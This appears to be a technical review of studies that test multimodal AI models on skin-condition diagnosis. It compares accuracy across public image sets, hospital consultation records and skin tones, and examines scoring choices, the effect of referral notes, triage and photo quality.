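PanDerm did better at separating benign lesions from malignant ones than at naming them. The version that used only dermoscopic images had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians, but the expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

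### Photographs taken by patients

Most photos people take of their skin don't show lesions that a doctor would biopsy. In September 2026, Dolphin and Knowles tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on SCIN, a dataset of photos from members of the public that mostly show rashes and infections. They had no biopsy results, so they measured how often each model agreed with dermatologists and compared that with how often the dermatologists agreed with one another.

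They did this by setting aside one dermatologist at a time. Suppose three dermatologists, Ana, Ben and Cleo, look at the same rash. Ana lists eczema first and ringworm second. Ben lists only ringworm. Cleo lists contact dermatitis first and eczema second.

1. The researchers set Cleo aside and combine the other two lists. A first choice earns 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3. Ringworm gets 1.5 points and eczema gets 1, so ringworm is the joint first choice.
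2. Cleo gave two diagnoses, so the researchers count only the model's top two. Suppose these are ringworm and psoriasis.
3. They mark Cleo and the model against the combined list, using the same rules for both.
4. They repeat the process with Ana set aside, and then with Ben.

Over 78 cases, this makes 234 comparisons. Dolphin and Knowles scored each comparison on four measures, which differ in how many answers count and whether one colleague or both must support the match. Cleo passes only the loosest measure, because Ana also listed eczema. The model passes all four. In the table below, each model's first figure is based on photographs alone, and the second on photographs plus the patient's details.

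| What counts as a match | Dermatologist set aside | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer that either colleague listed | 74.4% | 68.4 / 64.5% | 56.8 / 64.1% | 55.1 / 53.0% |
| First answer, if either colleague listed it | 58.1% | 55.1 / 50.6% | 43.2 / 50.0% | 34.2 / 39.3% |
| Any answer that both colleagues listed | 30.8% | 30.8 / 27.3% | 24.8 / 26.1% | 19.2 / 20.5% |
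| First answer, if it is the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1 / 25.1% | 21.8 / 22.6% | 17.1 / 22.2% |

Gemini matched the dermatologists on the strictest measure (bottom row), scoring 29.1% against their 28.6%, a difference of about one of 234 comparisons. It trailed the dermatologists by six points, or about 14 comparisons, on the loosest measure (top row).

The likely reason is that the two colleagues often disagreed. If their lists have nothing in common, neither a third dermatologist nor a model can match a diagnosis that both listed. The strict measures therefore give credit mainly for cases on which dermatologists agree, and Gemini matched those diagnoses as often as a dermatologist did. The loose measures also give credit for a diagnosis that only one colleague listed. Dermatologists matched a diagnosis of this kind, but no shared one, in 43.6% of comparisons and Gemini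 in 37.6%, which accounts for the whole six-point gap. When a rash was ambiguous, Gemini was somewhat more likely than a dermatologist to suggest something that neither colleague had listed.

With only 78 cases, both the parity and the gap are uncertain, because chance could move a figure near 30% by up to ten points either way. The dermatologists' score of 28.6% does not mean that they misdiagnose seven rashes in ten, because some of SCIN's 370 diagnostic categories are very narrow. For example, SCIN splits one type of fungal infection by body part, so a dermatologist or model that recognises the fungus but picks the wrong body part scores zero on every measure that depends on that answer.

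Claude Sonnet 4.6 also lost points because of how it worded its diagnoses. The researchers used software to convert each free-text answer into a SCIN category, and about a tenth of Claude's diagnoses were too specific to convert and were counted as wrong. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered Claude's score on the strictest measure by about five points, which is most of the gap between Claude and the dermatologists.

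### How 78 cases remained

The photographs were relatively good, because Dolphin and Knowles started from the 318 cases whose images all three dermatologists had judged adequate. The public release combines the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list without marking where each dermatologist's begin. Each dermatologist's diagnoses run from most to least confident, so the researchers took any rise in confidence as the start of the next dermatologist's list. They kept a case only if this produced exactly three lists, each with one to three different diagnoses.

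This method tends to discard easy cases. If all three dermatologists gave a single diagnosis with top confidence, the numbers never rise and the software can't separate the lists. The dermatologists were less confident on average and gave more diagnoses for the 78 remaining cases than for the 240 discarded ones. Both the models and the dermatologists would probably agree more often on the full set.

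Dolphin and Knowles also left out the strongest models available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because of access and cost, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what AI can do. That is a reasonable guess, but price was a poor guide to performance among the models they tested. Gemini cost less than half a US cent per case and outperformed Claude, which cost about five times as much. GPT-4o-mini came last, but this may have more to do with its age than its price, since it dates from July 2024.

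None of these results is broken down by skin tone. Roughly 18 of the 78 cases (23%) came from people who reported type V or VI skin. In a group that small, chance could shift the measured accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in either direction, so a breakdown would have shown little.

### Patient details and stated confidence

Dolphin and Knowles also gave the models the patient's age group, sex, skin type, symptoms, body part affected, how long the problem had lasted and the patient's own description of the type of problem. Claude improved on all four measures, by up to 7.3 points. Gemini got worse on all four, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. GPT-4o-mini improved on three and got worse on one. The researchers offer no explanation, and in a sample of this size some of the changes may be noise. Because they added all the details at once, the effect of stating skin type can't be separated from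 the effects of the other details.

The dermatologists had seen background information about the patients, which makes it more impressive that Gemini matched them from photographs alone. When Gemini also had patient details, which made the comparison fairer, it fell 3.5 points behind them on both strict measures. Its lead over Claude on the loosest measure also shrank from 11.6 points to 0.4.

A patient might use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to see a doctor. Dolphin and Knowles asked the models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5 across all 318 cases. When Gemini gave a rating of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Higher ratings did go with more agreement with the dermatologists. The researchers treat a rating of 5 as a claim to be right every time, which is debatable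 because a five-point rating is not a probability.

The models' confidence in their first diagnosis hardly varied from case to case. It averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 for every model, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that sent patients to a doctor only when the model's confidence was low would miss many of the cases that dermatologists find hard.

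### Typical pictures of common conditions

Scores are higher when the pictures show well-known diseases in their usual form. *Large language models for dermatological image interpretation* (Cirkel, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models, tested in December 2024 on 500 pictures from two online dermatology atlases. The pictures showed psoriasis, vitiligo (loss of pigment), rosacea and erysipelas (a bacterial infection that turns the skin red). The researchers chose these diseases partly because each has distinct visual features. The last column of the table is a simple average of the scores for the four diseases, while the overall figure gives more weight to diseases with more pictures.

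| Model | Psoriasis (254) | Vitiligo (108) | Erysipelas (85) | Rosacea (53) | Overall | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 79% | 49% | 66% | 67.8% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 63% | 13% | 68% | 63.8% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 78% | 64% | 36% | 19% | 61.4% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 48% | 61% | 45% | 51% | 50.8% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 57% | 22% | 55% | 49.0% | 47% |
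| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 56% | 32% | 57% | 46.6% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 37.0% | 37% |

Psoriasis makes up 50.8% of the pictures, so a program that always answered "psoriasis" would score as high as Llama 3.2 90B and higher than three of the other models. The smaller Llama model ranks third because of the same imbalance. It recognised 78% of the psoriasis pictures but only 19% of the rosacea ones, and it falls behind the larger Llama on the simple average.

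The larger Llama also scored lower because Cirkel and colleagues counted every refusal as an error. It refused to diagnose 91 pictures, many of them of intimate parts of the body. It was right on 62% of the pictures it did diagnose.

Cirkel and colleagues think some of the atlas pictures were probably in the training data, so even these scores may overstate the models' accuracy. No biopsies confirm the labels, and the study does not split its results by skin tone.

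The highest scores came from a test focused on psoriasis alone. *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis, severity grading* (Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues, 2026) used 303 photographs from a university hospital in Budapest, 163 of psoriasis and 140 of conditions that resemble it, such as eczema and ringworm. A clinical photographer took every picture under controlled lighting, 15 to 30 centimetres from the skin. Boostani and colleagues first prompted the models for only the most likely diagnosis.

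| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity for psoriasis | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.1% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 37.8% | 89.3% |

Three dermatologists got all of the same photographs right, so these were clear examples. The marking was also generous, because any answer except psoriasis counted as correct for a condition that only resembled it. Seven photographs showed mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma, and a model that labelled them eczema would have been marked correct on all seven.

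When a model recognised psoriasis, Boostani and colleagues asked it to grade the severity and recommend a treatment. ChatGPT-5 matched the dermatologists' grade 93.3% of the time, and the dermatologists judged 83.7% of its treatment recommendations appropriate. Gemini's figures were 82.7% and 53.2%. These percentages exclude the psoriasis cases each model missed. Across all 163 psoriasis photographs, ChatGPT-5 both recognised the disease and recommended an appropriate treatment in about 78%, and Gemini did so in about 20%.

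All 80 psoriasis patients had type II or III skin. The 80 comparison patients included four with type I and six with type IV, and nobody in the study had type V or VI. The 93% figure therefore may not hold for darker skin, where psoriasis looks different.

### Comparing scores across tests

These scores are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. ChatGPT-5 scored 93% on psoriasis, below the dermatologists' 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 29% on SCIN matched the dermatologists' score there. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than either, scored 42% on MILK10k, which is a harder task than identifying psoriasis.

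The same model can score very differently on different sets of images, even for one disease. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the psoriasis photographs from Budapest but 70% of those from the online atlases. The Budapest photographer used the same setup each time, whereas the atlas pictures come from many sources. The prompts also differed, and the versions of GPT-4o may have too. Accuracy is also lower on cases from hospital consultations.

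Accuracy also depends on how many answers are possible. Random guessing would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, one time in six on Lynch's list of six diagnoses, and less than one time in 300 on SCIN's 370 categories. The mix of diseases can also change which model ranks first. In Lynch's test, Claude Fable 5.1 identified one more lesion correctly than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra would lead by 47% to 44% if all six diagnoses counted equally.

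Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models answered the same prompt about the same images, so it is hard to tell how much newer versions have improved at reading skin images. Boostani and colleagues, however, tested two generations of ChatGPT side by side. ChatGPT-5 scored three points higher than ChatGPT-4o, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

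## Tests on hospital consultation records

A doctor who asks a dermatologist for advice usually sends photographs with a short note, which may include the doctor's own guess at the diagnosis. The public collections contain no such notes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five models on real requests that doctors in the Yale New Haven hospitals sent between 2014 and 2023. The records cover 5,811 consultations and 46,405 clinical photographs. For 2,351 of the consultations, the researchers had the text of the referring doctor's note.

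### The same question about four sets of pictures

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran the models on the public collections Fitzpatrick17k, SCIN and DermNet, an online atlas from New Zealand with 19,559 photographs. They sampled 2,000 cases from each set and asked the models for the three most likely diagnoses, without giving them a list to choose from. GPT-4o then checked whether any of the three matched any diagnosis in the reference. For the hospital cases, the reference was the dermatologist's conclusion at the end of the consultation.

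Only GPT-4.1 and InternVL are general-purpose models. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B specialise in medicine, and SkinGPT-4 in dermatology. The table gives top-3 accuracy.

| Model | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Hospital, images only | Hospital, images and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25% | 32.35% | 48.60% | 24.65% | 38.93% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.55% | 20.00% | 39.50% | 13.35% | 28.75% |
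| InternVL-Chat v1.5 | 7.70% | 4.15% | 20.25% | 8.25% | 21.45% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 5.50% | 8.10% | 7.75% | 4.10% | 27.45% |
| SkinGPT-4 | 2.55% | 3.10% | 11.05% | 1.50% | 6.10% |

When given only images, GPT-4.1 scored 8 to 24 points lower on the hospital cases than on the public sets. Jiang and colleagues write that no model improved on the hospital cases, but InternVL scored twice as high there as on Fitzpatrick17k, where its accuracy was very low.

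The scoring was slightly harsh. When dermatologists checked a sample, GPT-4o had failed to credit about a fifth of the answers they accepted. The rate was similar for public and hospital cases, so harsh scoring can't explain the drop between them.

Missing answers could affect GPT-4.1's hospital score more. The researchers left out cases with no response, and the published margins of error imply that the score covers only about 1,670 of the 2,000 sampled cases. If GPT-4.1 refused to answer the rest and refusals counted as errors, its score would be about 21%.

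### Notes that suggest a diagnosis

Every model scored higher when it was also given the referring doctor's note. LLaVA-Med gained the most, rising from 4% to 27%, nearly level with MedGemma-4B. It could diagnose almost nothing from the photographs alone, so it probably got most of the additional correct answers from the note. Jiang and colleagues did not test the models on the notes alone, so their results don't show how much the photographs still contributed once a model had the note.

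Just under half of the notes in the sample were "leading", meaning that the referring doctor proposed a skin diagnosis. The proposal could be right or wrong, and the researchers did not separate the two. They report how often a note corrected a wrong answer (the gain rate) and how often it spoiled a right one (the loss rate). These are GPT-4.1's figures:

| | Note without a suggested diagnosis | Note with a suggested diagnosis |
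|---|---|---|
| Right from images alone | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Gain rate, as a share of cases wrong from images alone | 21.5% | 37.5% |
| Loss rate, as a share of cases right from images alone | 32.8% | 23.0% |
| Right from images and note | 32.2% | 46.6% |

The two rates are shares of different groups, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Out of 100 cases with a leading note, GPT-4.1 got about 23 right from the images alone. With the note added, it got 5 of those wrong and 29 others right, for a total of 47. Out of 100 cases with a note that suggested nothing, it got 24 right from the images alone. With the note added, it got 8 of those wrong and 16 others right, for a total of 32.

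SkinGPT-4's loss rate of 84% is a share of the few cases it had diagnosed correctly from images, but the paper's discussion treats it as a share of all cases, saying that context worsened performance in as many as 84% of them. The margins of error are consistent with a loss of 16 out of 19 correctly diagnosed cases, in a group of about 1,000.

Leading notes helped GPT-4.1 more than the other kind did, presumably because the referring doctors were often right. Its loss rate was also lower with leading notes, although the margins of error overlap. Some of the losses may be unrelated to the notes, since a model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Asking the image-only question twice would have shown how often that happens.

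Experiments with deliberately wrong text show the danger more clearly, though none of them used skin images. In *MC-CXR* (2026), ten models read chest X-rays, and a misleading preliminary note overturned 78.1% of the answers they had got right from the image alone. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers did the reverse, keeping the clinical text and swapping the X-ray. MedGemma's accuracy fell only from 76% to 72%, so it can't have relied much on the image.

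*ROUNDS* (2026) gave models the same incorrect diagnosis, attributed to either a clinician or a layperson. Every model did worse on every dataset when the suggestion was attributed to a clinician. When GPT-5-mini switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a clinician's suggestion, the wrong answer was the suggested diagnosis 87.9% of the time. If the same holds for skin images, a chatbot is likely to diagnose ringworm when a patient says "my doctor thinks it's ringworm", whatever the photograph shows.

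### Urgent conditions

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models could pick out patients who needed to see a dermatologist urgently. They used a hospital list of dangerous diagnoses, including toxic epidermal necrolysis (in which the skin dies and peels off), severe drug reactions and ulcerating melanoma. A model flagged a case if one of its diagnoses resembled one on the list.

The test for resemblance was loose. GPT-4o scored similarity from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a resemblance. This method classified 44% of the hospital cases as severe, but also 18.5% of the SCIN cases, a surprisingly high share for rashes that people photographed at home.

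| Hospital cases | Sensitivity, images only | Specificity, images only | Sensitivity, with note | Specificity, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% | 73.2% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.6% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 23.2% | 74.7% | 64.5% | 49.2% |

The notes raised sensitivity largely because the models flagged more people when they had them. In 100 consultations, 44 of them urgent, GPT-4.1 would flag 16 urgent cases and 15 others from images alone, and 26 urgent cases and 23 others with the notes. Its flags would be right 52% of the time without the notes and 53% with them, compared with 44% for flagging patients at random.

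Shorter summaries that dermatologists wrote while logging the cases worked a little better, with 60.4% sensitivity and 65.4% specificity for GPT-4.1. However, a dermatologist who already had a diagnosis in mind may have chosen what to include based on it.

Jiang and colleagues consider triage a more realistic use for these models than diagnosis. The sensitivity figures alone give that view some support, but the specificity figures make it hard to accept. Even with the notes, GPT-4.1 would miss 18 of the 44 urgent cases. On the public sets, where it had only images, it flagged 16 to 21% of severe cases.

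### Vague descriptions of the skin

Dermatologists rated a sample of answers from the four open models, but none from GPT-4.1. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for following the instructions, medical accuracy and "specificity". Specificity here means how well the answer picked out features relevant to the reference diagnosis, not how well the model avoided false positives.

MedGemma-4B's wrong answers on hospital images scored 4.6 for following instructions and 3.4 for factual accuracy, but only 1.2 for specificity, compared with 4.3 for its right answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail more because they miss telling visual details than because of weaknesses in medical knowledge or reasoning.

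This is plausible, but part of the result follows from the rating scale. The dermatologists knew the reference diagnosis, so an answer that mistook psoriasis for ringworm and described features of ringworm would get a low mark for describing features of psoriasis. The sample was also small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per model in each setting, which would mean that MedGemma-4B gave only eight correct answers on hospital images.

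*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about MedGemma-4B. The researchers matched the output of the model's image encoder directly to disease names. On Fitzpatrick17k, the encoder alone was right 28% of the time, compared with 17% for the complete model, so useful visual information was lost between the encoder and the answer. When the researchers covered the lesion in 200 pictures, MedGemma-4B still offered a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma. It is unknown whether GPT-4.1 loses visual information in the same way, because outsiders can't test its encoder separately.

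### Why accuracy fell on hospital cases

Jiang and colleagues asked the same open-ended question about all four sets, so it can't explain the drop. But it helps explain why all their scores are so far below the 93% that ChatGPT-5 reached in the psoriasis test by Boostani and colleagues, which was marked more leniently.

The larger share of severe cases in the hospital records explains only a little of the gap between hospital and public-set scores. GPT-4.1 was right on 19.5% of the severe hospital cases and 28.6% of the others. If severe cases had been as rare in the hospital as in the public sets, its overall score would have been about 27% instead of 25%, which would close roughly two points of a gap of 8 to 24 points. MedGemma-4B scored slightly higher on severe cases than on the others, although the margins of error overlap.

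Jiang and colleagues also blame rarer and more complex diseases, particularly drug eruptions (rashes caused by medicine), and messy photographs with uneven lighting, several lesions and distracting backgrounds. Their design can't separate these two causes. They don't report accuracy for individual diagnoses or ratings of picture quality.

Poor photography seems unlikely to be the main cause, though. Members of the public took the SCIN pictures, and GPT-4.1 scored twice as high on those as on photographs by hospital staff, some of whom worked in dermatology. The number of pictures may matter more than their sharpness. The prompt refers to "this dermatology image", but hospital consultations had an average of eight photographs each. If a model received only one of them, that photograph may not have shown the feature that settled the diagnosis.

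The reference diagnoses also make the public sets easier than the hospital records. SCIN's dermatologists worked from the photographs and the patient's answers to a few questions. The hospital dermatologists could examine the patient, ask about medicines and order tests, so the photograph may not contain enough information to reach their diagnosis. No dermatologists diagnosed the Yale cases from the photographs alone, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4.1's 25%.

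*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much the mix of diseases can affect accuracy. The researchers tested a specialised Google classifier on 2,250 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. Its top-3 accuracy was 74% on clinicians' photographs and 71% on patients' own. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the classifier's training data, accuracy rose to 84% and 79%. The unfamiliar mix had therefore lowered its accuracy by 8 to 10 points, more than the difference between clinicians' and patients' photographs. Researchers can't make the same correction for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not published the mix of skin diseases in the model's training data.

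### Patients' photographs and clinicians' photographs

The Yale photographs come from hospital staff, while a chatbot usually gets pictures from the patient. A review, *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, reports that roughly 5 to 20% of images taken by trained clinicians are of poor quality, compared with 10 to 40% of those taken by patients. Photographs from people already treated for melanoma were no better in *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma*. Only 24% of the first photographs they sent in were properly in focus, and 41% were good enough for a clinical decision.

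To measure how much this affects diagnosis, Saade, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, photographed each of 360 patients in Beirut in three ways. Dermatologists and trainees then diagnosed the patients remotely, and the researchers compared these diagnoses with those made in the clinic.

| Who took the photographs | Same diagnosis as in the clinic | Reviewer asked for the patient's history |
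|---|---|---|
| Patient, without help | 79% | 64% |
| Patient, after brief training | 84% | 59% |
| Trainee dermatologist | 87% | 47% |

The patients are the same in every row, so the mix of diseases can't explain the difference. Brief advice on lighting, focus and framing recovered about five of the eight points. The reviewers were human, so a model might lose more or less than eight points.

Stragyte, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, with 83 patients in Lithuania who photographed themselves after reading instructions. An experienced dermatologist made the same diagnosis from the photographs as in person in 63 cases (76%). From the photographs, the dermatologist identified both confirmed melanomas but missed the one confirmed carcinoma. The agreement may be somewhat inflated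 because the dermatologist could have remembered the earlier diagnosis.

Comparisons of patients' and clinicians' photographs are harder to interpret when the photographs show different people, because patients and clinicians photograph different problems. In the San Francisco data, dermatologists were more accurate on patients' photographs (87%) than on clinicians' (79%), even though the patients' photographs were worse. Rikhye and colleagues attributed this to the mix of conditions, but the gap widened from 9 points to 12 when they resampled the cases so that both sets had the same mix, so something else must have made the clinicians' cases harder.

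Skin colour also differs between patients' and clinicians' photographs. In an earlier analysis of the same clinics, *Differences between Patient and Clinician Submitted Images*, Rikhye, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians were more likely to have taken the picture when the patient had type V or VI skin, was over 60 or had a skin growth. Patients' photographs were blurrier and showed more background. A model tested on clinic photographs of dark skin may therefore find pictures taken at home harder, and collections of patients' pictures will tend to include too few people with dark skin to measure the effect. In the 2025 classifier study, skin type was not significantly linked to errors, but only 63 of the cases had a recorded type of V or VI.

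### Newer models on clinic records

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, and the open models in the Yale test are small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do much better on hospital cases, but their results on public images, such as GPT-6 Astra's 42% in the test by Lynch, are not enough to predict this with confidence. Newer models may also use notes differently, since extra patient details made Gemini 3 Flash Preview less accurate in the test by Dolphin and Knowles.

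Nobody appears to have repeated the Yale test with a newer model. Outsiders can't repeat it because the hospital records remain restricted, but the restriction also makes the photographs less likely to end up in a company's training data.

The other recent tests on clinic records are much narrower. Mijares, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model*, used 68 biopsied pigmented lesions from Indiana University clinics. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 only the images but gave DermFlow, a commercial dermatology system, the patients' histories as well, so the histories alone could explain a difference in results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, from August 2026, covers Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 200 clinic cases of blistering mouth diseases, with histories. The researchers excluded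 blurred photographs.

### Inpatient conditions on light and dark skin

Jiang and colleagues did not split their results by skin tone. The nearest substitute is *A Comparison of ChatGPT-4 Vision's Diagnostic Accuracy for Inpatient Skin Conditions* (McGrath, Fagan and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on the 15 skin conditions that most often lead to hospital admission in the United States. The pictures came from journals, a textbook and the image library VisualDx, not from hospital records. For each condition, the researchers chose five pictures of white skin and five of skin of colour, defined as types IV to VI. They matched the pictures in pairs by type of condition, location and severity, and two dermatologists confirmed that each one showed enough for a diagnosis.

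| | White skin | Skin of colour | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 43 of 75 (57.3%) | 32 of 75 (42.7%) | 0.103 |
| Right answer in top three | 55 of 75 (73.3%) | 47 of 75 (62.7%) | 0.221 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a large gap. For first answers, the data are consistent with anything from no disadvantage on darker skin to a disadvantage of about 30 points. McGrath and colleagues also compared the two groups as if the pictures were unrelated, although they were matched in pairs. A test that used the pairs might have detected a smaller difference.

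The matching makes this a fairer comparison than DDI, where the darker-skinned group had many more cases of uncommon cancers. ChatGPT-4 Vision included the right diagnosis in its top three for four of five drug eruptions on white skin but only one of five on skin of colour. For contact dermatitis, it did so for all five cases on white skin and two of five on skin of colour. Together with psoriasis and hives, these conditions account for the whole top-three gap, with 15 of 20 right on white skin and 7 of 20 on skin of colour. On the other 11 conditions, the score was 40 of 55 in both groups.

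All four are inflammatory conditions in which redness is an important sign on light skin, which fits McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that redness is harder to see on darker skin. But with only five pictures per condition and skin group, a pattern like this is easy to find after the fact. There was no such gap for melanoma, and ChatGPT-4 Vision missed mycosis fungoides in all ten pictures, on both light and darker skin.

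## Biopsy-confirmed lesions compared across skin tones

McGrath and colleagues had so few melanoma images that they could have detected only a very large gap between skin tones. Two 2026 studies each tested newer models on several hundred biopsied lesions and split the results by skin tone. Bhagwat and colleagues found that two chatbots were much worse at naming cancers on type V and VI skin than on lighter skin, but Frederickson and colleagues found no decline on darker skin. Both teams tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models does not obviously explain the conflicting results.

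### Cancers on dark skin in DDI

Bhagwat and colleagues uploaded all 656 DDI photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026. They used the browser versions, as a patient would, started a new temporary chat for each photograph, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses in order. Neither model refused any request.

One reviewer then compared each list with the biopsy result. A list scored 3 if the right diagnosis came first, 2 if it came second, 1 if it came third and 0 if it was missing. If a lesion was a squamous cell carcinoma and the model answered "wart, squamous cell carcinoma, eczema", the list scored 2. A model that put the right answer first 70% of the time and otherwise left it out would average 2.10.

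| Average score, 0 to 3 | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2, cancers | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cancers | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, harmless lesions | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, harmless lesions | 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.96 |

From the lightest to the darkest skin group, ChatGPT's score on cancers fell by half and Gemini's by more than two thirds. Gemini was clearly the better model on light skin but had no lead on types V and VI. On harmless lesions, Gemini scored almost the same on light and dark skin, and ChatGPT scored slightly higher on dark skin, though that difference could be due to chance.

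The paper also counts how often the right cancer was missing from all three answers, which it calls a "lethal miss". This happened for 86 of the 171 cancers with ChatGPT (50%) and 55 with Gemini (32%). It does not give these counts for each skin group, but the average scores and subtotals narrow them down:

| Cancers whose diagnosis was missing | Types I–II (49 cancers) | Types III–IV (74) | Types V–VI (48) |
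|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 18 to 26 | 31 | 29 to 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 to 14 | 13 | 28 to 37 |

Gemini left out the right diagnosis for at least 58% of the cancers on type V and VI skin, and for at most 29% of those on types I and II.

The term "lethal miss" is harsh because the list may still include a different cancer. If any listed cancer counts as a warning, ChatGPT's lists included one for about 67% of the cancerous lesions and Gemini's for about 81%.

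ChatGPT and Gemini both raised many false alarms. Specificity was 42.5% for ChatGPT and 22.9% for Gemini, which listed a cancer for 374 of the 485 harmless lesions. About 26% of all DDI lesions are cancers, compared with 27% of those Gemini flagged and 29% of those ChatGPT flagged, so a warning barely raised the probability that a lesion was cancer. Both models often mistook moles and seborrhoeic keratoses for melanoma, and warts for squamous cell carcinoma. Asking for three diagnoses probably added to the false alarms.

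### Telling the model the patient's skin type

Telling the models a patient's skin tone might help if they misread dark skin. To test this, Bhagwat and colleagues gave each model each photograph three more times, adding a sentence that stated the patient's Fitzpatrick group, correctly once and incorrectly twice. Including those to the original prompt, which didn't state a group, the models gave 5,248 replies.

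The correct skin-type label made little difference. ChatGPT's top-1 accuracy rose from 23.0% to 25.3% and Gemini's from 31.6% to 32.6%. Across both models, the odds of a higher score were 1.16 times as high with the correct label (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.40), which is consistent with no effect. A label that was wrong by one group had no apparent effect (odds ratio 0.99). For a label that was wrong by two groups, such as "type V–VI" for a very pale patient, the odds ratio was 0.88 (0.70 to 1.12).

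The only sign that a wrong skin-tone label might hurt accuracy came when the label was off by two groups, which is possible only for patients at the ends of the scale. These patients account for 97 of the cancers. With that label, ChatGPT's diagnosis changed from right to wrong for ten of these cancers and from wrong to right for two (p = 0.043). For Gemini, the counts were six and five. The researchers planned this comparison as exploratory and did not correct the p-value for running two tests. They also never sent an identical prompt twice, so they did not measure how much replies vary between attempts. Gemini's changes nearly cancel out, which suggests that some replies vary regardless of the label, and this variation may partly explain ChatGPT's result.

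Bhagwat and colleagues did not test whether the correct label narrowed the gap between light and dark skin. They suggest that the label may carry too little information, or that a wrong label may interfere with how the model uses the image. Doctors use skin type to judge which diseases are more likely, but a model that already has the image may gain little from a rough category. In practice, few patients would tell a chatbot their Fitzpatrick type.

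### No decline in MILK10k

Frederickson and colleagues used OpenAI's API to send GPT-5.2 the dermoscopic images of 460 MILK10k lesions, 92 from each of five numbered skin tone groups, where low numbers mean dark skin. They asked the model to list the three most likely diagnoses and to say whether the lesion was malignant or benign.

| Skin tone group | Right diagnosis in top three | Benign or malignant, correct | Cancers called malignant | Harmless lesions called benign |
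|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (darkest) | 70% | 63% | 30 of 38 | 28 of 54 |
| 2 | 67% | 66% | 40 of 48 | 21 of 44 |
| 3 | 62% | 53% | 19 of 48 | 30 of 44 |
| 4 | 63% | 41% | 18 of 48 | 20 of 44 |
| 5 (lightest) | 66% | 55% | 23 of 48 | 28 of 44 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages in the paper. In the darkest group, GPT-5.2 had its highest accuracy at naming lesions and its second highest at classifying them as benign or malignant. Cancers made up a smaller share of this group than of the others, which lowered its scores because GPT-5.2 did better on cancers than on harmless lesions there. With the same share of cancers as the other groups, the scores would have been about 75% and 66%.

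With 92 lesions in a group, chance can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking on the naming task means little. Group 4 scored 41%, which is worse than a coin toss. Its Cohen's kappa was −0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This low result is probably due to chance, since random guessing would do this badly about 6% of the time in any one group, and there were five groups.

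The paper's description of GPT-5.2's performance as broadly consistent across skin tones is fair for naming lesions, but not for classifying them as benign or malignant. In the two darkest groups, the model labeled 81% of cancers and 50% of harmless lesions as malignant. In the three lighter groups, it labeled 42% of cancers and 41% of harmless lesions as malignant, about what guessing would produce.

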